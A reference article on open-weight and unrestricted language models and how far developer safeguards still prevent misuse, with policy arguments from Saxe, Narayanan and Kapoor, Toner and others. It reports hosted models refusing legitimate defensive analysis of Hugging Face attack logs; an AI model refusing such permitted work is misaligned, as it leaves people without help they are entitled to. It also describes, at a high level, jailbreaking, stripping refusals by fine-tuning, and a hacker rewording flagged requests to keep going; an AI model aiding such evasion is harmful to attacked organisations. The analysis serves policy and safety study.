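# Whether malicious actors will have unrestricted language models, and what that means for safeguards on other models

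## What an unrestricted model is and what safeguards can reach

A large language model is a program that answers requests in text or computer code and can increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Many of its abilities can be used for harm as well as good. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their software can also help an extortionist exploit them, and a model that explains virology to students may help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Developers therefore add safeguards. They screen what users type, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, train their models to decline certain requests, and sometimes keep their strongest model from the public.

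An unrestricted model is one that complies with harmful requests, either because it never had safeguards or because someone removed them. Developers ordinarily produce such a model while building an assistant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses the term "helpful-only" for this version, which answers every request and exists before safeguards are added. A developer's safeguards apply only to its own model, so someone who has an unrestricted model outside the developer's control can avoid them. How much protection the safeguards still give depends on how capable that other model is and how soon it becomes available, and researchers disagree about both.

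### Weights, and who holds them

A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that turn an input into an output. Setting these numbers through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with contributions from over 100 experts. The finished weights are stored in a file, which costs next to nothing to copy. Someone who has the file needs little else to use it. A study of how to protect weights from theft by the US research organisation RAND (2024) names two further requirements: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations into which the numbers fit. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

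With a hosted model, the file stays on the servers of the developer or a licensed company, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines and alter it. Customers can adapt some hosted models with their own examples, and some open releases include the training data and code, but the difference that matters for safeguards is whether people can download the file.

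Until a developer releases a model's weights, it can still change the model or switch it off. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot undo that release. Hugging Face and similar sites, where developers post their open models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users. It does not stop a motivated person who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere.

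Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Hospitals can run open-weight models without sending patient data to anyone else, and researchers can study how the models work internally. People whose language is neglected by large companies can adapt the models to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns about the misuse of open-weight models, but some of its safety research depends on access to weights.

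### Inside the weights, around the model, and on access

Two safeguards are built into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, typically by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes dangerous material, such as texts relevant to biological weapons, from the training data so that the model never learns it.

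Classifiers, monitoring and account bans operate outside the model. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer might combine them. One classifier, a separate screening program, checks each request and rejects the harmful ones. A second checks the request together with the answer and can block the answer. Both keep a log. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Bans depend on the logs to identify these users and on an identity check at sign-up to make it hard for them to come back under another name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a safeguarded model to comply anyway, and retrains the model and the classifiers on them every 24 hours.

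A developer can also limit who has access to a model, by serving only vetted customers or by not releasing it to the public. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, gives this as an example of a developer acting on an if-then safety policy, in which a dangerous test result triggers a restriction decided on beforehand.

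Very few of these safeguards work once the weights are public. A developer can ship a classifier with an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the classifier out, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial. Monitoring, bans and identity checks only work when requests pass through a service. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its own customers, but it cannot screen people who run the model themselves. The first download permanently ends any limits on access, which is why Zhang emphasizes what developers of open-weight models do before release.

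Once a model has been downloaded, the only safeguards left are those in the weights themselves. Refusal training is one of these, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Data filtering is more likely to last, because an attacker must supply the knowledge that the model lacks, whereas removing a refusal uncovers knowledge that the model already had. Casper and colleagues judge from the research so far that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field. It does little about simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to refuse. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because attack and defence draw on the same skills. They also think that enough fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples, can undo any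 safeguard in any model, including filtering, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome.

### Five ways to get an unrestricted model

An actor who wants an unrestricted model can:

- Train one. An organisation with enough data, computing power and skilled staff builds its own model and never adds safeguards.
- Distil one. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The new model comes without the original's classifiers and account checks.
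- Steal one. A thief copies the weights from the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Leaks are another matter: RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly.
- Modify an open-weight one. The actor downloads a model and fine-tunes the refusals away, or downloads a version on which somebody else has done the work. Thousands of such versions exist.
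- Jailbreak a hosted one. The weights stay where they are, and the actor looks for wording that gets past the safeguards. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a recipe that turns any harmful question into one the model will answer as if it were unrestricted.

An actor who jailbreaks a model still depends on its developer, who can fix the vulnerability, close the account or withdraw the model, and may have a record of everything the actor asked. Someone who trains, distils, steals or modifies a model ends up with a copy outside any developer's control. Safeguards on a hosted model can therefore hinder jailbreaking at any time, but distillation only while the copying is going on. To prevent theft, the developer needs computer security, which is separate from training a model to refuse. Nothing a company does to its own hosted model prevents a rival from publishing weights.

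### Who the actors are

Not everyone can take every route. For its study of weight theft, RAND ranked attackers on a scale by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

| Actors | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
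| Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

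Criminal and terrorist groups share a row because they have similar means. A criminal group wants income and will repeat a modest attack many times, while a terrorist group may need to succeed only once. Companies that work for states, such as hacking contractors, fall between the third and fourth rows, depending on how much infrastructure and legal cover the state gives them. A leading state could attempt all five routes, while an amateur could realistically only jailbreak a hosted model or download one that somebody else has modified.

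Developers are often vague about which of these people their safeguards are meant to stop. Zhang collected the descriptions of malicious actors in the published safety policies of twelve companies. The start-up Magic was unusually exact, describing someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some did not describe any. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose open-weight models nobody can withdraw after release, have mostly not published such descriptions.

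A group's money and headcount are also becoming less reliable guides to its hacking skill, because a good AI agent gives amateurs abilities they lack themselves. RAND had earlier given volunteers eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to attempt a set of hacking exercises. Almost nobody solved the harder ones, even among people with some technical background. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The exercises had no defender who could notice the intrusion and respond, so success against a guarded network would be rarer.

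### How much a safeguard prevents

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented:

Successful attacks prevented = n × e × (p − q)

Here n is the number of would-be attackers, and e is the share of them that a safeguard stops from using the safeguarded model. p is the chance that an attack succeeds with that model's help, and q is the chance that it succeeds with the best substitute (the best unrestricted model the attacker can use instead).

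Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and each has a 5% chance of success with the model (p) and a 1% chance with a substitute (q). Without the safeguard, 50 attacks succeed on average. If the safeguard stops 90% of attackers from using the model (e = 0.9), the 100 who get through succeed 5 times and the 900 who turn to the substitute succeed 9 times. The total is 14, so the safeguard prevents 36 attacks. If a better substitute raises q to 4.5%, those 900 attackers succeed 40.5 times, and the safeguard prevents only 4.5 attacks even though it still stops 90% of attackers from using the model.

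Attackers are not the only ones who already switch to another model when one refuses a request. After Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, two hosted Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus, refused to analyse the attack logs. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face...*. An attacker can make the same switch when a hosted model refuses.

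The formula is crude. It assumes that everyone the safeguard stops moves to the substitute, but some would give up, and then the safeguard prevents more than the formula allows. It also treats all attackers as equally able and all attacks as equally bad. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences in harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, separately for each kind of attack. It then multiplies the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model: 1 for public access to a hosted model, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, since people can copy the model and strip out its safety layers. The paper, too, describes its figures as illustrative.

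Much of the published risk modelling compares attacks with AI to attacks without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it, and its forecast of more successful attacks assumes that attackers can get the AI in question. That ratio measures how dangerous a capability is. Measuring what a safeguard achieves requires comparing the safeguarded model with whatever else the attacker could use, and the difference may be small even when both models are dangerous.

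Most of the dispute over safeguards is about q, e, and how long q stays below p. The evidence on q includes AISI's finding that leading open-weight models match the hacking skills of hosted models from four to seven months earlier. The value of e depends on how quickly attackers find jailbreaks and new accounts, which will differ between an amateur and an intelligence agency. Even if q eventually reaches p, the safeguard protects people until then. If the 1,000 attackers in the first example come evenly over a year, and q rises from 1% to 5% at midyear, the safeguard prevents 18 attacks in the first six months and none in the next six.

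The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Developers often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what other available tools make possible. In the formula, this is how much the release raises q. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. Eight releases that each raise q by half a percentage point take it from 1% to 5%. With each release the safeguard prevents only 4.5 fewer attacks, but after the eighth it prevents none.

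In reality p rises too, because developers keep releasing stronger models. If p rises to 10% and q to 6%, the safeguard still prevents 36 attacks, but 64 succeed instead of 14.

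## The view that safeguards will be sidestepped and defence must lie outside the model

A safeguard on one model prevents few attacks if attackers can switch to a model without it that is almost as good. Several security writers and policy researchers think hackers can already do this, or soon will be able to, and that the same will become true for other dangerous abilities. They conclude that governments and companies should put most of their effort into making attacks fail, whichever model the attacker uses.

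### The argument in steps

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some people who are able to do serious harm want a model that will help them do it.
2. They can get one that no developer controls.
3. That model will be nearly as useful to them as the best safeguarded model.
4. A developer that restricts its own model therefore does not prevent the harm, and protection has to come from somewhere else.

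The first three steps can be tested against evidence. Extortionists clearly have a motive, since they already make a living from hacking. Motive is harder to establish for starting an epidemic, which few people want to do. Access depends on which models developers publish and which of those an actor has the skill and hardware to run. Usefulness depends on the task. A model six months behind the best one may write scam messages just as well, yet miss a software flaw that the best one would find.

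Because access and usefulness vary, the conclusion can be true for an intelligence agency but not for an amateur. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, if only 100 can run the better substitute, which has a 4.5% chance of success, the other 900 must use the one with a 1% chance. The safeguard then still prevents about 33 attacks, compared with 36 when nobody has the better substitute and 4.5 when everybody does. The figure of 33 overstates the safeguard's value if the 100 are also the people who would do the most damage.

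### Hacking without leaving a log

Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published in June 2026 about a week after GLM-5.2's release, argued that attackers had just lost their main reason to avoid AI agents. Until then, even criminals who got past a leading model's account checks and refusals left logs with the provider, which investigators could later use to learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had held many attackers back.

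Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed the risk because it was the first open-weight model that software developers widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself. He expected that fine-tuning away its refusals would be trivial. Eight H200s, Nvidia chips for data centres, would be enough to run it in a warehouse, and compressed versions would need fewer chips. He relied on users' reports that it was about as good as the best hosted models at the coding that hacking requires, so this part of his case depends on how it does in proper tests.

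Saxe also predicted that criminals would start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. A customer of such a service needs neither the hardware nor the skill to run a model. He expected one person to supervise a team of agents as they break into a company's network and spread through it. Others would search privately for zero-days, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, or run long romance and investment scams with little human work.

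Meanwhile, the US government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos, a hosted model, and lifted the ban at the end of June, according to Lawfare. Saxe thought this was backwards, because defenders had lost a model that ran on private servers and was constantly monitored, while attackers had gained one that nobody monitored. He wanted the best models to reach security teams and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers also used them.

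Saxe concedes that logging worked, at least while there was no good substitute, but it did not work on everyone. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Tom Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Analysts learned his name because he carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server from which he was launching attacks. The safeguard barely slows down someone like this, so he does not need a substitute.

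Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare, mainly by tightening security in public agencies and companies, for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos on a desktop computer. He says open-weight models could not yet run a whole hacking campaign on request but were speeding up the work of experts. He also thinks the careless hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, though he cites no test of this.

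In the same newsletter, however, Uren defends repeated police takedowns of servers that criminals use to spread malware. Several of the services came back within six months, but Uren still thinks the takedowns are worthwhile because criminals have to spend time rebuilding and come to distrust one another. A safeguard that delays attackers by six months could be defended on the same grounds.

### What a model cannot tell from a request

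Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on substitutes. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on facts that the attacker leaves out.

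Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could only avoid writing phishing emails by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone growing a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. Refusal training would not prevent these uses even if nobody could jailbreak it.

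Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Because Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some safeguards in the model, the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest.

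Narayanan and Kapoor think hosted models have an important advantage. A developer can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened, which is much easier than judging a single request as it comes in. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 took away this protection. Taken together, the two arguments imply that refusals fail even on a hosted model because it lacks context, and that monitoring fails against anyone who has a private substitute.

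In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open weights. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also think that relying on a few models makes society fragile. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and attackers could exploit a flaw in a model that thousands of products share in the same way. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to take a shock and limit the damage.

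Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gain from nonproliferation at a few months. It cites as a precedent automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. When worms first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Both writers expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

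This position is in tension with Kapoor and Narayanan's wider thesis that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Attackers can skip that slow process, as they acknowledge, but a hospital that wants to use AI for defence cannot. If criminals take up a new model in weeks and hospitals need years, giving both the same access favours the criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan propose public investment, including AI-assisted security testing for organisations that cannot do it themselves and rewards for people who report flaws. They admit that the US federal government is bad at this kind of coordinated work, and suspect that restrictions look attractive partly because the executive branch can impose them on its own.

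### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner rejects the claim that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk of AI misuse. She attributes this claim to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into them. She accepts most of their case. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and science, and that this could at some point make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. She also agrees that there are enough malicious people that some will try, that society cannot reliably stop them at present, and that one success could kill thousands or millions.

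Toner objects that a policy can target either the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Preventing misuse means restricting a fixed capability. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so there are few developers to watch. The first model to reach a fixed capability may also be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

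She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first track a few large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner thinks critics of nonproliferation must also address the danger, since showing that a policy would fail does not reduce it. She proposes using the time between restricted and widely available models, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. To prepare for hacking, governments could train infrastructure operators and help them rework their security, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how the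 economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these measures, many of which do not involve AI, as a sketch.

Better forecasts can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Limited restrictions can also lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability. Toner approves of the current pattern, in which developers keep the most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, but she objects to trying to stop a capability from ever spreading. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation admit when pressed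 that they want a delay of only a year or two.

She doubts that the strategy would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. The strategy could fail against even a single threat if the buffer were too short or the repairs too hard. A new technique might also end a buffer without warning by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

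### Reducing harm after a model has spread

Toner's lists don't explain how to find the right measures for a particular threat. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that divides the path from a model to a disaster into five stages: development, diffusion (the model becomes available), use, initial harm and impact. Refusal training and limited release act on the first two stages. Adaptation, in the paper's terms, acts on the last three and assumes that the capability exists and has spread.

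Suppose a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer, in order to steal designs and sell them to a hostile state. Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each remaining stage:

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends tailored emails to employees | Avoidance: the company makes staff names and contact details hard to find, and the threat of punishment deters some criminals |
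| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: the company trains its staff, flags suspicious emails, and lets only a few people open the files, with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The state buys the files and copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: the company has planted misleading documents among the real ones, and its government discourages staff with unwritten know-how from working for that state |

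None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails. In the formula from the previous section, avoidance lowers the number of attackers (n), and defence lowers the chances of success with both the safeguarded model (p) and the substitute (q). Remedy reduces the harm from each success. When the substitute was nearly as good as the safeguarded model, the safeguard prevented only 4.5 of 50 successful attacks, whereas a defence that halves every attacker's chances would prevent 25 without any safeguard. When the substitute is poor, the safeguard cuts the 50 successes to 14, and adding the defence cuts them to 7.

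Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation to complement safeguards. They add that safeguards often block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without virology knowledge is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and doctors. Stopping the harm after the model has been used does not restrict the good uses.

Defence outside the model is hard to carry out, because society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The idea of defending outside the model has nevertheless become mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience one of its four main areas of research, on the grounds that growing misuse shows that prevention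 alone is not enough.

### The case for publishing weights

People who think strong open-weight models are unavoidable may still regret them. Saxe treats GLM-5.2 as an emergency, and *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* cites the ease of removing safeguards as a reason to worry more about open models. Advocates of open models make the stronger claim that publishing weights improves security.

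Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, made this case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. GLM-5.2 answered Hugging Face's requests when hosted models refused, and the company could keep its logs and credentials on its own machines. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on who uses it than on how it was made. He still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests. He also accuses some developers of closed models of stoking fear so that regulators will hold back their competitors.

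That same month, technology companies published a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. By early August there were 235, according to Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' in order to detect and simulate attacks, and that more teams can find and repair flaws in a model anyone can inspect. They concede that open weights carry their own risks, since modified versions are hard to trace.

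Their other main argument is about power. If only a few companies have the best models, everyone else depends on them, and a failure at one of them spreads widely. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point in Peter Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). He doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere, and questions leaving the most powerful systems to a handful of firms. The formula for attacks prevented does not account for this concentration of power. Someone could agree that open weights lead to more attacks and still prefer them to letting a few companies and government agencies decide who may use advanced AI.

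Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and companies that charge for closed models lose customers to free ones. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but not to assume the claims are wrong.

Defenders need strong models, but a developer could meet that need without publishing weights by giving vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer refusals. However, as the Hugging Face case shows, a company under attack may not have the right access when it needs it. Publishing the weights solves this problem but also gives attackers the same model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) leaves open whether a release lowers the overall risk, because that depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve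 and attackers get hold of them.

### Harms that are hard to defend against

Defence outside the model may not be possible for some harms. Software makers can write a fix for a flaw within days, but stopping an epidemic can require months of producing and distributing vaccines, and nobody can undo the deaths in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could be permanent. Adaptation works partly by trial and error, so it is least suited to disasters so severe that a society must prevent even the first one.

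Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes much more than information. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene. Governments can improve the screening of DNA orders and track dangerous materials now, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. How reassuring this is depends on how well the checks work and how much of the laboratory skill a model can teach.

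Defence can be slow in computing too. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon note in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. Developers have to test each repair because a bad one can do great damage itself. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Many hospitals and water utilities lack the staff to keep up with repairs, and flawed hardware can stay in use for decades.

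The lack of a good defence makes restriction more valuable only if restriction works. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a country which relies on restriction will neglect other defences, so a single breakthrough that makes training cheap would expose all the unrepaired weaknesses at once. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against combining restriction with the investment they want.

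### Who holds back first

An adaptation buffer exists only if whoever first develops a capability keeps it from the public for a while. If an open-weight developer is first and releases its model immediately, attackers and defenders get the capability on the same day. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that an open-weight release of Mythos in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that is roughly right, Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was very valuable, even though others would eventually catch up.

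Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models, disagreed. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might undersell the turbulence ahead. He also pointed out that an attacker who finds a flaw must still complete several steps before doing any harm.

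GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April, because it arrived months later, when selected defenders had already been using Mythos to find and repair flaws. A quiet first month for GLM-5.3 could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the delay helped.

The best-known critics of nonproliferation still see some value in holding a model back. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. Ee and Kraprayoon also favour limited access, but they list its drawbacks: useful products reach people later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about its model, and organisations without access fall behind.

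They worry most that nobody will use the time. They compare this to China during the Covid-19 pandemic, where strict controls kept the virus out for about two years. Many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and the Chinese vaccines were less effective than the mRNA vaccines available elsewhere. When the controls ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

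## The view that restriction is worth it, by one developer or by all

Some people think a developer that limits its own model does good even if rivals soon catch up. Others think restraint by one company leaves attackers too many alternatives, so they want governments to regulate every developer and to control model weights and the chips that run them. A company can restrict its own model right away, but controls on everyone require agreement between governments that distrust each other.

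### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing, and faked or abusive posts on social media.

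OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It hoped only to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Selected partners got early access to the larger versions. OpenAI published the May version partly because it believed many groups could already train an equally good model.

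Other developers went along with OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 for a while. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had published a full-size copy. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose staged release for their own models. According to a later review by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others. By November, however, other developers had released larger models.

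It is much harder to say whether the delay protected anyone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused the versions already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but only as a demonstration. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the version already public at 6.72, so the last release probably changed little. CSET recalls that many machine learning researchers suspected a bid for publicity and complained that they could not check results from a model they did not have. GPT-2 is decent evidence that developers can coordinate informally for some months, but poor evidence about the benefits, because there was probably not much danger to begin with.

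### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had already fixed, into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

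People without security expertise could use the model's skill too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it overnight to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on another machine, and by morning they had a complete exploit. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so any rival making the same improvements could expect to get it too.

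Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this expected spread as the main reason for urgency. The company thought others would soon have similar models, possibly including developers who cared less about safe deployment. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws first. Carlini and colleagues add that over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but think attackers could gain in the short term if companies release such models carelessly.

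Anthropic also did not think its safeguards were ready, and it limited release as a temporary measure. It wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but first had to get better at detecting and blocking their most dangerous outputs, and planned to practise on a less capable Opus model. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards covering hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's first model of this class for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted defenders and infrastructure companies.

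Nine weeks is a short time to find and repair flaws. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but these still had to be repaired. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected well-resourced defenders to have a temporary advantage. She thought other developers would probably have comparable models within three to twelve months, while Anthropic said that securing the world's infrastructure might take years. Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, nevertheless thought the extra time for them was "a reasonable trade-off".

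### What else one company's restraint achieves

One company's safeguards also continue to stop attackers who lack the skill or hardware to run an unrestricted model themselves. This benefit would shrink if criminals started selling easy access to such models, as Saxe predicts they will.

Hosting a model also lets its developer monitor what people attempt. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, a policy it says has real costs for its business. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and relies on monitoring to catch those that work. Even if the most careful attackers have moved to private models, monitoring can reveal new methods before they spread widely.

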